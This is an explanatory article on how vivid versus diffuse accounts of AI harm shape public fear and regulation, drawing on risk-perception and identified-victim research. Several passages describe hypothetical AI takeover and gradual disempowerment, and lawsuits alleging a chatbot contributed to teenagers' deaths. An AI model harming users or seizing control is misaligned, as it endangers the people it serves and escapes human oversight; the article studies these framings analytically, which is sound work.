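# Do Vivid or Diffuse Accounts of AI Harm Change Which Risks Get Regulated?

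## What is a vivid account of AI harm, and what is a diffuse one?

Journalists, campaigners, companies, researchers and lawmakers frame AI risk when they choose which features of AI's current or possible future harms to stress, so that the audience sees one problem and one kind of remedy. For example, a teenager's death after long talks with a chatbot can be described as the result of a faulty product, a gap in mental-health care or a lapse of supervision at home, and each description points toward a different law. Arguments about these choices grew louder after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Critics complained that talk of AI catastrophe draws concern away from harms already happening, a claim known as the distraction hypothesis.

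A vivid account describes a harm in concrete, emotional terms that are easy to picture. It often features an identified victim, a particular person whose name or photograph comes to represent the harm. A diffuse harm is spread across many people, each of whom loses a little or never learns the cause. The harm is also bureaucratic when it comes from institutions' automated decisions about hiring, credit, insurance or welfare. Much of the law on the subject concerns algorithmic discrimination, in which automated decision systems treat protected groups unequally.

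"Vivid" describes how a harm is told, while "diffuse" describes how a harm is spread across people, so the two are not quite opposites. A diffuse account presents a diffuse harm as it occurs, through rates, categories and trends, without a particular person or a moment when the harm happened.

### What makes a telling vivid

The usual definition comes from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross, who wrote in 1980 that vivid information is emotionally interesting, concrete enough to provoke images, and close to the audience in a sensory, temporal or spatial way. Later researchers have objected that emotion and imagery happen in the reader, so the definition doesn't explain how to write a vivid message. *The Moderating Effects of “Dark” Personality Traits and Message Vividness*, a study of terrorist propaganda, instead measures vividness by how specific the text is about people, their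 actions, the setting and the outcome.

Including closeness in time in the definition of vividness is awkward for AI. If a harm must be near in time to be vivid, then no future harm can be vivid, and nobody could ask whether vivid warnings of a future disaster sway people. Closeness in time therefore has to be treated as a question separate from the definition.

In 2000, *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*, by the psychologists Smith and Shaffer, tested how vivid wording affects what people remember. Each of 45 students read one of three versions of the same health advice. The plain version stated that alcohol slows reactions and so raises the chance of an accident. Another described "bloody, bone-crushing accidents", and another described reactions slowing "to a snail's pace". Students rated both embellished versions about 8 for vividness on a nine-point scale, against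 6.4 for the plain one. Readers of the crash version recalled about 6.5 of the arguments on average, while readers of each of the other two recalled 4.2. The sample is small, but it is plausible that a vivid image helps people remember an argument only if the image is relevant to it. If so, the killer robots that illustrate so many articles about AI may well not help readers remember the arguments.

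### Two questions, four combinations

Public debate tends to conflate whether an account of harm is vivid or diffuse with whether the harm is present or future. For example, when Hoes and Gilardi (2025) set out the distraction hypothesis in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they contrasted speculation about extinction with "the less dramatic but real and present dangers of AI". This wording associates drama with future harms and dullness with present ones. They were more careful in their measurements, asking separately whether AI could cause a harm, how likely the harm was and how large its impact would be.

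The labels "near-term" and "long-term" are no better. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found researchers using the pair for four things at once, none of which is vividness: how advanced the AI systems are, how far off their effects are, how certain those effects are and how extreme they are. As a result, people talked past each other. For example, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's case for worrying about such machines did not depend on their arriving soon.

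Once time and telling come apart, there are four combinations.

| | Harm happening now | Harm feared for the future |
|---|---|---|
| **Vivid account** | A named teenager's death after talking to a chatbot | A machine takeover told as a story |
| **Diffuse account** | Biased screening of job applicants | A slow loss of human control |

The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's part in his death, and the case is heading for a jury, according to Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026), an Italian trade-press report. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law announced a suit over the death of a 15-year-old, leading with a parent's remark that because OpenAI may talk to children, "I can no longer talk to mine." Both accounts are plaintiffs' allegations, but they are vivid because each describes a particular person, with an age, a family and an ending.

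Biased screening has none of these. Suppose a program passes 30 of every 100 applicants from one group and 27 of every 100 equally qualified applicants from another. Three of every 100 applicants in the second group have lost an interview, but nobody can tell which three, because every rejected applicant gets the same email. The harm is visible only as a ratio between the two groups' pass rates, once someone compares thousands of decisions.

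A catastrophe scenario is an account of a possible future AI disaster, up to human extinction. The best-known is machine takeover. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) retells Bostrom's 2003 thought experiment, in which a superintelligent machine has the single goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The machine works out that people might switch it off and that their bodies contain material it could use. These fears are mainly about frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time.

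*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the slow loss of control. It argues that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because they need people. About 60 percent of American national income pays for labor, and states depend on taxes from citizens who work. If AI systems come to do most of that work more cheaply, a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens. This does not require AI systems to rebel. In the milder version of the scenario, people may even grow richer while their say in economic decisions shrinks, and their rising wealth would hide the harm.

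### The same harm, told two ways

A harm can move from one row of the table to the other without changing. After someone stole watches from a shop in 2018, Detroit police sent a blurry still from the shop's video to the Michigan State Police, whose face-recognition search returned an expired driver's license photo of Robert Williams. Detroit police then showed the photo in a lineup to a security contractor who had seen only the same poor footage. In January 2020 they arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours. According to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, by the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him, nobody had publicly reported a wrongful arrest based on face recognition before.

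A diffuse account of wrongful arrests from face recognition describes error rates: the search tools misidentify people of color more often than others, and police fail to catch some of the wrong matches. Williams (2021) gave a vivid account in *I Did Nothing Wrong. I Was Arrested Anyway*, describing how he had to explain to his girls that "a computer got it wrong, but the police listened to it anyway". In a statement from the ACLU of Michigan, one of his lawyers called him "a face of movement" against the misuse of the technology, which fits the idea of an identified victim. In June 2024, Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its rules, as White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. The changes apply beyond his case. Detroit police must now have independent evidence before they arrest anyone on a match, and the settlement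 requires an audit of every case since 2017 in which they used the technology to get a warrant. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* included a diffuse figure in June 2026, reporting that police had made over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in recent years.

Unlike the rejected job applicant, Williams was in a cell, so he asked why, and someone eventually had to tell him. Other bureaucratic harms may never produce a case like his, because nothing prompts the people they hurt to ask.

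Extinction is also treated as both vivid and diffuse: some critics find warnings about it too sensational, and others find them too abstract. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 academics in 2020 about which stories dominate talk of AI and which are absent. They labeled one dominant kind "existentially spectacular" and concluded that everyday stories get less attention because they are less sensational. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want to mobilize the public against AI risk, take nearly the opposite view in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They call the danger abstract and its threats "diffuse or long-term", and extinction came last of six themes in their message test.

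Both groups are right about the accounts they have in mind. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement asking the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as it treats pandemics and nuclear war. The statement describes no particular machine, place or victim, whereas *The Terminator* has all three. Trippenbach and colleagues add that stories of AI bias can seem abstract too, so extinction and discrimination, supposedly rival concerns, face the same difficulty.

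Some topics are still easier to turn into stories than others, but that ease is a poor guide to danger. One of Chubb and colleagues' interviewees, a humanities scholar, granted that Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark have "wonderful stories" in their books, which make runaway AI easy to talk about, but said this did not mean it was "where the greatest risk lies". Several of the academics went further and dismissed human-level AI as science fiction, a judgment from 2020 that looks much less plausible now. The scholar's point still holds, though a danger that is easy to dramatize may also be a large one.

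### Sudden and slow catastrophe

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, which she defines as human extinction or a decline from which humanity's potential never recovers. Under the decisive hypothesis, which is the conventional view, a superintelligent system causes the catastrophe through an abrupt, large-scale event. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and reinforce one another, weakening markets, governments and public trust, until a triggering event, possibly a modest one, causes a collapse that society cannot undo. She compares this process to climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up to a large total.

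An account of a decisive catastrophe has a plot, with a culprit, a turning point, and a last chance to stop it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as having no single agent leading to a single defining event. Kasirzadeh tells it as a story anyway. Her "perfect storm", a phrase she traces to a book and disaster film about a fatal storm at sea, takes place in 2040, when criminals break into homes through smart mirrors and refrigerators and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Still, the scenario is organized more by category than by plot, moving from manipulation to insecurity, surveillance, economic destabilization, and lost rights.

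Her distinction also blurs the line between present and future harms. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about existential risk, said that his concerns were different from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, and that he did not think hers were "existentially serious". If the accumulative hypothesis is right, the harms that worry Gebru can be early stages of the catastrophe that worries Hinton. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh makes a related criticism of other philosophers' model of how humanity might survive AI. She thinks it covers too few of the ways a catastrophe could start.

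Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that the slow scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, real societies notice problems, argue about them and push back, and people act on what they expect to happen, as when depositors empty a sound bank because of a rumor. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that companies that profit from replacing people will spend some of that profit on influencing politics and public opinion, which will weaken resistance just as people come to need it. The outcome then depends largely on whether the public recognizes a slow harm in time, and therefore on whether anyone finds a way to tell it as a story.

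### From an account to a law

In the simplest picture of how an account of AI harm leads to regulation, the account raises public concern, concern becomes support for regulation, and that support draws lawmakers' attention. A legislature then enacts a law, and the law survives repeal, the courts and preemption, which is federal action that overrides or blocks state law. Evidence for one of these steps does not establish the next, so showing that an account moves people does not show that it changes the law.

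Hoes and Gilardi, for instance, measured how people rated AI's risks after reading headlines, which is a measure of concern. Concern can stay the same for years. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60 percent of people worry about losing control of AI, but in their own survey in five countries, the public ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. AI therefore has low salience, meaning that people consider it less important than other issues, even if it worries them when a pollster asks about it.

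Schiff and Schiff's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* describes a late 2021 experiment on American state legislators. Those who received a story, such as Williams's arrest, engaged 30 percent more than those who received only basic information about the organization that wrote to them. Engagement meant clicking on the material, or registering for or attending a webinar. This is evidence about attention, and it doesn't show how legislators would vote.

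The links need not run in order, either. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that elites and institutions do most to settle policy when an issue has low salience, so a law can pass with hardly any public concern behind it. The cause may then be something unrelated to framing, such as the cost to business or party politics. Williams's case changed police rules in Detroit through a lawsuit, without any action by a legislature.

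Showing that a story led to a law would not prove that the story distorted regulation. Regulation is distorted when governments regulate risks in a different order from the one a stated standard would give, and a story might lead lawmakers to the risk that the standard puts first.

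## Why do people want some dangers regulated more strictly than others?

Public concern is the first step between an account of harm and a law, and since the 1970s psychologists have studied why some hazards cause more of it than others. The number of deaths explains only part of the difference. Cars kill or injure many more people each year than nuclear power, yet nuclear power often feels less safe. The usual explanation comes from the psychometric paradigm, a method in which people rate many hazards on numerical scales and researchers look for the qualities associated with fear and the desire for tighter control.

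### Thirty hazards and nine scales

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues published the founding study in 1978. Their 76 participants, who were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organization, and members' husbands, judged 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, food coloring, smoking, surgery, cars and nuclear power. In 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online, using the same 30 items and nearly the same wording (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016).

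In both versions, participants began by ranking the hazards, some by the risk of dying and others by the benefit to society, and gave each a number, starting from 10 for the lowest. They then judged whether each hazard's present risk was acceptable and, if it was too high, how many times safer the hazard would have to become. The researchers had explained that an unacceptable risk calls for "serious action, such as legislation", so the answers double as a rough measure of the wish for regulation. Finally, participants scored every hazard from 1 to 7 on nine qualities. These are the 2013 averages for nuclear power and cars:

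| Scale, from 1 to 7 | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary to involuntary | 5.08 | 3.04 |
| Immediate to delayed | 4.39 | 2.23 |
| Known to unknown, for those exposed | 3.59 | 2.14 |
| Known to unknown, for science | 2.47 | 2.15 |
| Uncontrollable to controllable | 2.19 | 4.41 |
| New to old | 3.73 | 5.70 |
| Kills one at a time to kills many at once | 5.97 | 4.10 |
| Accepted calmly to dreaded | 5.28 | 2.56 |
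| Certain not to be fatal to certain to be fatal | 5.71 | 4.68 |

Many of these qualities go together. People tend to see the hazards they dread as fatal, and when science understands a hazard poorly, the people exposed to it tend to know little about it too. Factor analysis is a statistical technique that combines scales that rise and fall together into a few scores, called factors. It gives each scale a loading between −1 and 1 that shows how closely the scale follows each factor. In 2013, two factors accounted for 84 percent of the variation among the 30 hazards, and a third would have added only 6 percent. One was unfamiliarity, on which ignorance among the people exposed had a loading of 0.98, and newness, delayed harm and scientific ignorance had loadings nearly as high. The other was dread, on which the gut reaction had a loading of 0.90, lack of control 0.88 and the power to kill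 many people at once 0.85.

The makeup of the two factors, dread and unfamiliarity, has changed over time. In 1978, involuntary exposure and lack of control were associated with unfamiliarity. By 2013, lack of control was associated mainly with dread, and involuntary exposure equally with both. The change may come from the hazards or the participants, but the samples are too small to tell which.

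Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, give a larger map that places about 80 hazards according to 18 qualities. Slovic used the same kind of map in a 1987 article that researchers often cite for the terms "dread risk" and "unknown risk". Nuclear reactors and radioactive waste are high in both dread and unfamiliarity, while cars, bicycles and power mowers are low in both.

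### Which quality predicts the wish for strict rules?

People want some dangers regulated more strictly because they dread them more, according to Slovic and colleagues. The higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier laypeople thought it was, the more they wanted its risk reduced, and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. Across the original 30 hazards, average perceived risk had a correlation of 0.68 with dread, 0.71 with how likely a mishap was to be fatal, and 0.05 with familiarity, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

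Nuclear power combines the qualities that make people dread a risk. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), the same three psychologists found that people rated it at or near the extreme on every undesirable quality, while they saw X-rays, which also involve radiation, as more voluntary, more familiar and less deadly. When asked how many people nuclear power would kill if the next year were disastrous, almost 40 percent of respondents said more than 10,000. People were apparently judging nuclear power by its worst imaginable year, and catastrophe scenarios encourage them to judge AI the same way.

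Unfamiliarity is a poor predictor of how risky a hazard seems from day to day. In 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber even found that better-known hazards seemed riskier, which makes sense for smoking and handguns. Unfamiliarity is a much better predictor of how people react when something goes wrong. Slovic and colleagues asked 78 students to imagine an accident that killed one or two people in each of 30 activities, and to rate how far it would serve as a warning of similar or worse accidents. This warning value correlated more strongly with unfamiliarity (0.71) than with dread (0.58), and the two together predicted it closely, with a correlation of 0.92.

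In a smaller study, 21 women compared ten invented accidents, including a bus that skidded on ice and killed 27 people and a partial reactor meltdown that killed one. Their ratings of suffering rose with the number of deaths. Their worry, and the effort they wanted society to spend on preventing a repeat, rose with how much the accident revealed about a hazard that nobody fully understood. Slovic and colleagues explain the response to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the same way. It killed nobody immediately, but people took it as a sign that engineers did not have the technology under control, and stricter regulation followed.

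Chatbots are new, and few people understand why they produce the replies they do, so one death after a long conversation with a chatbot may carry this kind of warning, while the sinking of one more small fishing boat would not. Experiments on identified victims are better suited to showing whether readers respond to the warning or to the sad story of one person.

Evidence that people want stricter rules for the dangers they fear more is mixed. In 1978, people tended to want more safety from the hazards they considered riskier, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in two groups of participants. In 2013 the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. Participants ranked handguns as the riskiest of all 30 items, yet on average thought their present risk was about right. They wanted cars to be five to eight times safer but nuclear power only about two and a half times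 safer, the opposite of what dread would predict.

One possible explanation is that participants were asked about the present level of risk. By 2013 nuclear power had been under strict rules for decades, so people who dreaded it may still have been content with those rules. Another is that individual answers were noisy, as suggested by the fact that the 2013 participants also wanted police work made more than twelve times safer. Still, asking how much people fear a hazard is a poor substitute for asking what they want done about it. The same is true of AI polls, since frontier models had few rules of their own until recently, and people may fear an AI hazard that no regulator covers yet.

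Fox-Glassman and Weber also found that several hazards seemed more catastrophic in 2013 than in 1978. Ratings rose by about 2 points on the seven-point scale for private aviation and handguns, and by about 1.5 for skiing and mountain climbing. They suggest that vivid recent events caused the increases. In the month before the 2013 survey, an airliner had crashed in San Francisco and a shooting in Florida had left seven people dead. A few months earlier, *The New York Times* had published an elaborate multimedia account of a fatal avalanche. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the two samples also differed. The 1978 participants came from one civic group in Oregon, while the 2013 participants were more varied and came from across the United States. If the explanation is right, vivid accounts can raise ratings of the qualities that make up dread, and a hazard's place on the map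 depends partly on recent accounts of it.

### Whose fear is an average?

The strongest criticism of the paradigm is that it averages ratings across people. A high correlation across hazards means that the hazards people dread more on average are also the ones they find riskier on average, but not that a person who dreads pesticides more than a neighbor does will also find them riskier. Slovic and colleagues tested this on their own data from 95 laypeople by comparing individuals' ratings of one hazard at a time. The correlation between dread and perceived risk fell from 0.68 to an average of 0.19, and the one for fatality fell from 0.71 to 0.26. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so dread explained almost half of the differences between hazards but about 4 percent of the differences between people. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg later made this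 loss of explanatory power a central complaint against the approach.

Slovic and colleagues partly explained why the pattern is weaker among individuals than in averaged ratings. One person's careless ratings obscure the pattern, and averaging removes that noise. People also use scales differently, with some avoiding extreme numbers, and when everyone agrees that a technology is dreadful, there are no differences to correlate. They pointed to a study of nuclear power whose 367 respondents included members of an environmental group, carwash attendants and nuclear engineers, chosen so that opinions would vary. It found many of the same relationships between individuals as across hazards. The explanation is reasonable, but Slovic and colleagues claimed only "modest support" for applying the theory to individuals.

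Averages may be the more useful figures for regulation, since lawmakers answer to the public as a whole, but they can also hide disagreement. Handguns may have averaged "about right" in 2013 because some participants wanted far fewer of them and others wanted more, although the published averages can't confirm this. One group of researchers found four kinds of people in risk data. Some looked mainly at benefits, some looked mainly at risks, some weighed the two, and some saw every useful activity as safe and every useless one as dangerous. A vivid account of harm is unlikely to affect all four in the same way.

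Other critics doubted that individual psychology could explain these preferences. In 1982 the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that psychometric studies ignored the social processes that help decide which risks a society fears. Harry Otway and Kerry Thomas argued the same year that disputes about risk were often really about whether institutions deserve the power to decide, and about who gets the benefits and who bears the harm. On this account, trust and political outlook shape how people rate risks. Slovic and colleagues replied that knowing how people think about risk is useful for policy even if it can't settle every question, and that such research can challenge official assumptions as well as support them.

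The scales also limit what participants can express. When researchers asked open questions about industrial plants, nobody mentioned future generations, although people gave them weight once they appeared on a list. When Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky asked which causes of death resembled each other, participants grouped homicide with war and terrorism, despite very different scores on the standard qualities. Johnson and Tversky suspected that people viewed nuclear power less favorably because of its likeness to nuclear weapons. The May 2023 statement on AI extinction offered the public a similar comparison by putting AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.

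### How people rate AI

The original participants could rate "nuclear power" because they had a fairly definite picture of it, whereas "AI" covers a hiring program, a chatbot and a hypothetical superintelligence, so a single rating for it would mean little. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) instead used 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years. A sample of 1,100 people, representative of Germany, each rated 15 randomly chosen statements for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and whether the development would be positive or negative overall, which gives about 230 ratings per statement. The team converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

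The average risk rating was 34.7 and the average overall value was −19.7, so the public was wary. Benefit was the strongest predictor of a statement's overall value, with a standardized weight of 0.67 against −0.49 for risk, and the two together explained 96 percent of the differences between statements. Likelihood had almost no relationship with value, meaning people disliked a development about as much whether or not they expected it to happen. The 96 percent figure describes averages and would be much lower for one person's opinions.

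*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), by Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, compared how 52 people in Germany and 60 in China rated the same 71 statements. The German participants were more cautious and the Chinese more optimistic. Benefit again counted for more than risk among the Germans (weights of 0.72 and −0.34), while the Chinese participants weighted the two about equally (0.48 and −0.46). These were convenience samples, and each statement received only about a dozen ratings per country, so the contrast is only a lead for further research.

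Neither survey included a question about dread or unfamiliarity, but their risk ratings are the closest thing to a measurement for the harms that recur in the debate on framing. The table gives results from the larger German survey.

| Development within ten years | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans can no longer control AI | 18.1 | 57.2 | −23.8 | −45.8 |
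| AI destroys humanity | −19.8 | 42.3 | −29.4 | −43.4 |
| AI decides on hiring, promotions and terminations | 24.5 | 58.0 | −29.7 | −45.5 |
| AI decides who gets an important loan | 35.7 | 42.1 | −13.4 | −32.9 |
| AI prefers certain groups of people | 13.0 | 38.2 | −21.2 | −32.5 |
| AI leads to personal loneliness | 25.9 | 39.8 | −29.8 | −43.5 |
| AI is a conversation partner in elderly care | 34.0 | −5.9 | 25.9 | 18.1 |

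People rated automated hiring as risky as loss of control, and clearly riskier than the destruction of humanity. This casts doubt on the assumption that the public finds bureaucratic harms dull. However, the statement about hiring doesn't mention bias, and the one that does, about AI preferring certain groups, was rated less risky. People seem to have been worried about a machine making decisions about their jobs.

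### Three AI harms on the map

Without ratings of dread and unfamiliarity, we have to guess from the definitions where AI harms belong on the map, and a survey could show those guesses to be wrong.

A machine takeover is the easiest AI harm to place. It would be uncontrollable, fatal, catastrophic and involuntary, and the technology is new and poorly understood even by its makers. These traits group it with nuclear reactors, for which the paradigm predicts the strongest wish for strict rules. The German ratings fit only partly, because loss of control scored near the top for risk but extinction did not. Likelihood and risk were barely related across the 71 statements, so the possibility that people thought extinction too unlikely to be a high personal risk is a weak explanation for its lower score.

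Deaths that follow conversations with a chatbot should score somewhere in the middle on dread, because they happen one at a time and the user chose to start the conversation. The score should be higher when the user is a child, whose choice is hardly voluntary. These deaths should also score high on unfamiliarity, because companion chatbots are new, the harm builds up over weeks, and parents may know nothing about it. Brauner and colleagues included no statement about such deaths. Their closest statement, about a chatbot as company for the elderly, was among the three that people rated safest and had the second-highest overall value of all 71. Keeping an old person company is very different from talking to a teenager in crisis, but the rating suggests that people did not fear conversational chatbots in general. If so, a shocking case could change their minds considerably.

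Biased screening of applications is hard to place on the map of perceived risks because the 1978 study asked people to consider the risk of dying, and a rejected application doesn't kill anyone. One of the study's nine scales even runs from killing people one at a time to killing them in large numbers. On other scales, the harm is involuntary, applicants can't avoid it through skill or care, and they don't know they are exposed to it. The nearest match among the original 30 hazards may be food preservatives, which people in 2013 rated as fairly involuntary, delayed in their effects and little known to those who eat them, but hardly dreadful. Preservatives scored 17 for perceived risk, compared with 64 for nuclear power.

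The comparison with preservatives predicts indifference, but the German survey found alarm. One reason could be that the paradigm was built around deadly hazards and misses the harms of lost jobs and lost chances. Another could be the wording. "AI decides on hiring" describes an actor making a decision about the reader, which emphasizes that the harm is involuntary and uncontrollable. A statistic about unequal pass rates emphasizes neither. If the wording made the difference, an account of automated hiring can reach the dread side of the map without describing a victim or a death, as long as it presents the reader as subject to a machine's decision they can't control.

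### From perceived risk to support for rules

Brauner and colleagues asked participants to choose the single most important focus for governing AI. Human control and supervision came first with 45.3 percent, followed by transparency with 13.0 percent and data protection with 11.7 percent. Only 4.8 percent chose diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. The paradigm would predict this result, since control is also central to dread. But the result doesn't show that people prefer laws on catastrophe to laws on discrimination, because a rule that a person must review every automated rejection is also a rule about human control. A campaigner against biased hiring software might win more support by asking for a human decision-maker than by asking for fairness.

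Trust affects how much risk people see. Brauner and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, which pools earlier studies, in which trust in AI systems built for specific tasks and familiarity with them lowered perceived risk, while privacy worries raised it. In their own German data, people who felt able to understand and use AI saw somewhat less risk in it, and older people saw somewhat more. Familiarity here means a person's own experience with AI, whereas in the psychometric studies it means how old and well understood a hazard is, and there it had almost no relationship with perceived risk.

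People who distrust AI don't necessarily want the government to regulate it. In a 17-country survey from February 2023, which Brauner and colleagues summarize, trust in AI depended heavily on whether people thought institutions had safeguards in place, and many doubted that regulation worked. Someone who fears AI and distrusts the regulator may see little point in a new agency. Brauner and colleagues also cite a 2021 comparison in which Chinese respondents supported government control of technology more than Germans did, although people in China are generally more accepting of new technologies. They attribute this difference to the two countries' political systems. An account of harm may therefore make people more afraid of a technology without making them want more state control of it.

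## Does one person's story move people more than a statistic?

Campaigners who open with a named victim expect one person's story to persuade readers whom statistics don't persuade. Nisbett and Ross, whose definition of vividness most researchers still use, argued in 1980 that concrete, emotional information influences people's judgments more than dry evidence that ought to carry more weight. Two years later, the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory experiments and called the effect "weak if existent at all". In *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, Kisielius and Sternthal (1986) reported that vividness often left attitudes unchanged and could make them either more or less favorable.

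Two experiments from 1988 suggest why people still believe vivid messages are more persuasive. Rebecca Collins, Taylor and two colleagues found that people rated a vivid message as more persuasive than a plain one, even though it did not change their attitudes more. A campaigner who tests a story by asking readers whether it is compelling may therefore get a misleading answer.

### Vivid and plain messages compared

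*Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) pooled 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. Each experiment randomly gave people a vivid or a plain version of a message, then measured their attitude toward a product or behavior, their intention to act, or both. On average, vivid messages improved attitudes by d = 0.31 and strengthened intentions by d = 0.39, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individuals differ). By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

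These effects are larger than Taylor and Thompson's review would suggest, but they are probably overestimates. When Blondé and Girandola removed the most extreme results, the averages fell to 0.17 and 0.22. They had also left out experiments that reported a non-significant result without the means needed to compute d, so the averages omit some of the failures. Their test for missing unfavorable studies fell just short of the usual 0.05 significance threshold, with p-values of 0.07 and 0.09. They concluded that this bias was unlikely, which seems generous because their plot of the results was lopsided.

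The effects behind the average also vary widely. Three of the experiments compared a story or anecdote directly with statistics. De Wit, Das and Vet found a very large effect on intentions (d = 2.22) among 118 Dutch internet users who read a health message. Hong and Park, with 181 American students, found a d of 0.12 for attitudes, and Keller and Block, with 190 participants, found −0.08.

Vividness seemed to have more effect in experiments whose participants remembered more of the message. It also improved attitudes more when the topic was pleasant, such as a product for sale, than when it was unpleasant, such as testing for HIV. AI harm is an unpleasant topic. Personal testimony changed intentions more than other vivid devices did, which favors the campaigners. However, some of these comparisons rest on as few as four or five experiments. It made no clear difference whether the vivid details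 fitted the argument, although Smith and Shaffer's experiment on drinking and driving suggests that it should.

### Five dollars and a girl named Rokia

The best-known evidence for the power of one person's story is about donations. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid people on and around a Pennsylvania university campus $5 to fill in a survey about technology products. Each person received five one-dollar bills, an envelope and a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. People could put any amount up to $5 in the envelope, and the charity received whatever they gave.

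In one of the four experiments, 159 people each read one of three letters. The first gave figures about hunger in Africa, such as the more than three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. The second showed a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, and said that the reader's donation would go to her. The third combined Rokia's story with the figures.

People who read only about Rokia gave $2.38 on average, and people who read only figures about millions of hungry children gave $1.14. This is the identified-victim effect, the tendency to help a particular person more than an anonymous or statistical one. Adding the figures to Rokia's story cut the average gift by about 40 percent, to $1.43, which was statistically no different from the average for the figures alone.

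Small and colleagues explain the result through two kinds of thinking. A particular child quickly arouses sympathy, which prompts giving. Figures lead people to calculate, which weakens sympathy for the child without creating any for the millions. In another of their experiments, which supports this account, half of the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific people than to statistics. The lesson cut gifts to Rokia from $2.83 to $1.36, while gifts in response to the figures barely changed, from $1.17 to $1.26. In a further experiment, people who had just solved arithmetic problems gave Rokia less than people who had just described their feelings about words such as "baby".

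The evidence on feelings is weaker. In the experiment with the lesson, readers of Rokia's story did not report significantly stronger feelings than readers of the figures, although feelings and gifts were more closely linked among those who read the story without the lesson. There are also possible explanations other than sympathy. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) discussed four possible causes in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*. One candidate is proportion. A gift to Rokia helps one child out of one, whereas the same gift to Malawi helps a tiny fraction of those in need.

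Small and colleagues think people's only error is valuing lives inconsistently. They don't conclude that people gave Rokia too much, because nobody knows the right amount to give. They add that charities may raise more money in total by using a poster child, even if some of it goes to the wrong place.

### Fifty-three times in a hundred

Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, point out that Rokia's letter differed from the other in more than its subject. It also had a photograph, told a story instead of listing facts, explained what the money would do, and concerned a child, while the figures in the other letter included adults. Any of these differences could have increased donations.

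Hart and colleagues ran two online experiments to separate the explanations. In the first, 924 Americans read an appeal for poor single mothers that described one woman, five named women, millions of women, or one woman together with the millions. In the second, 1,085 Americans read nearly the original text about Rokia, or a "many" version that replaced her name with "girls across the East African country of Kenya". Each text was paired with a photograph of a child, a map or no picture. The researchers measured feelings, donations, willingness to volunteer and support for government aid. Neither the number of victims nor the pictures made a significant difference to any of these in either experiment. In the first experiment, people felt more and supported aid more strongly when the women were American than when they were Kenyan.

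These null results have limits. Participants said how much of a $50 prize they would donate if they won it, which is easier than handing over cash. The experiments could also have missed a very small effect, and the wider evidence suggests the effect is very small. A 2016 meta-analysis that Hart and colleagues cite pooled 41 tests and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and the help people offered.

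With a correlation of 0.05, a random person who read the story would give more than a random person who read the statistic about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if the story had no effect. The formula d = 2r/√(1 − r²) converts the correlation r into a difference of 0.10 standard deviations between the group averages. If gifts follow a bell curve, the gap between two random people varies √2 times as much as one person's gift, so the story's advantage is 0.10/√2, or about 0.07 standard deviations of that gap. About 53 percent of a bell curve lies below that point. The figure is approximate because real gifts don't follow a bell curve and many people give nothing.

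An effect this small is also hard to detect. By a standard rule of thumb, an experiment needs about 1,600 people reading each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a d of 0.10. Small and colleagues tested 159 people in three groups. Small experiments that find an effect tend to overestimate it, because only a difference that chance has made large reaches statistical significance.

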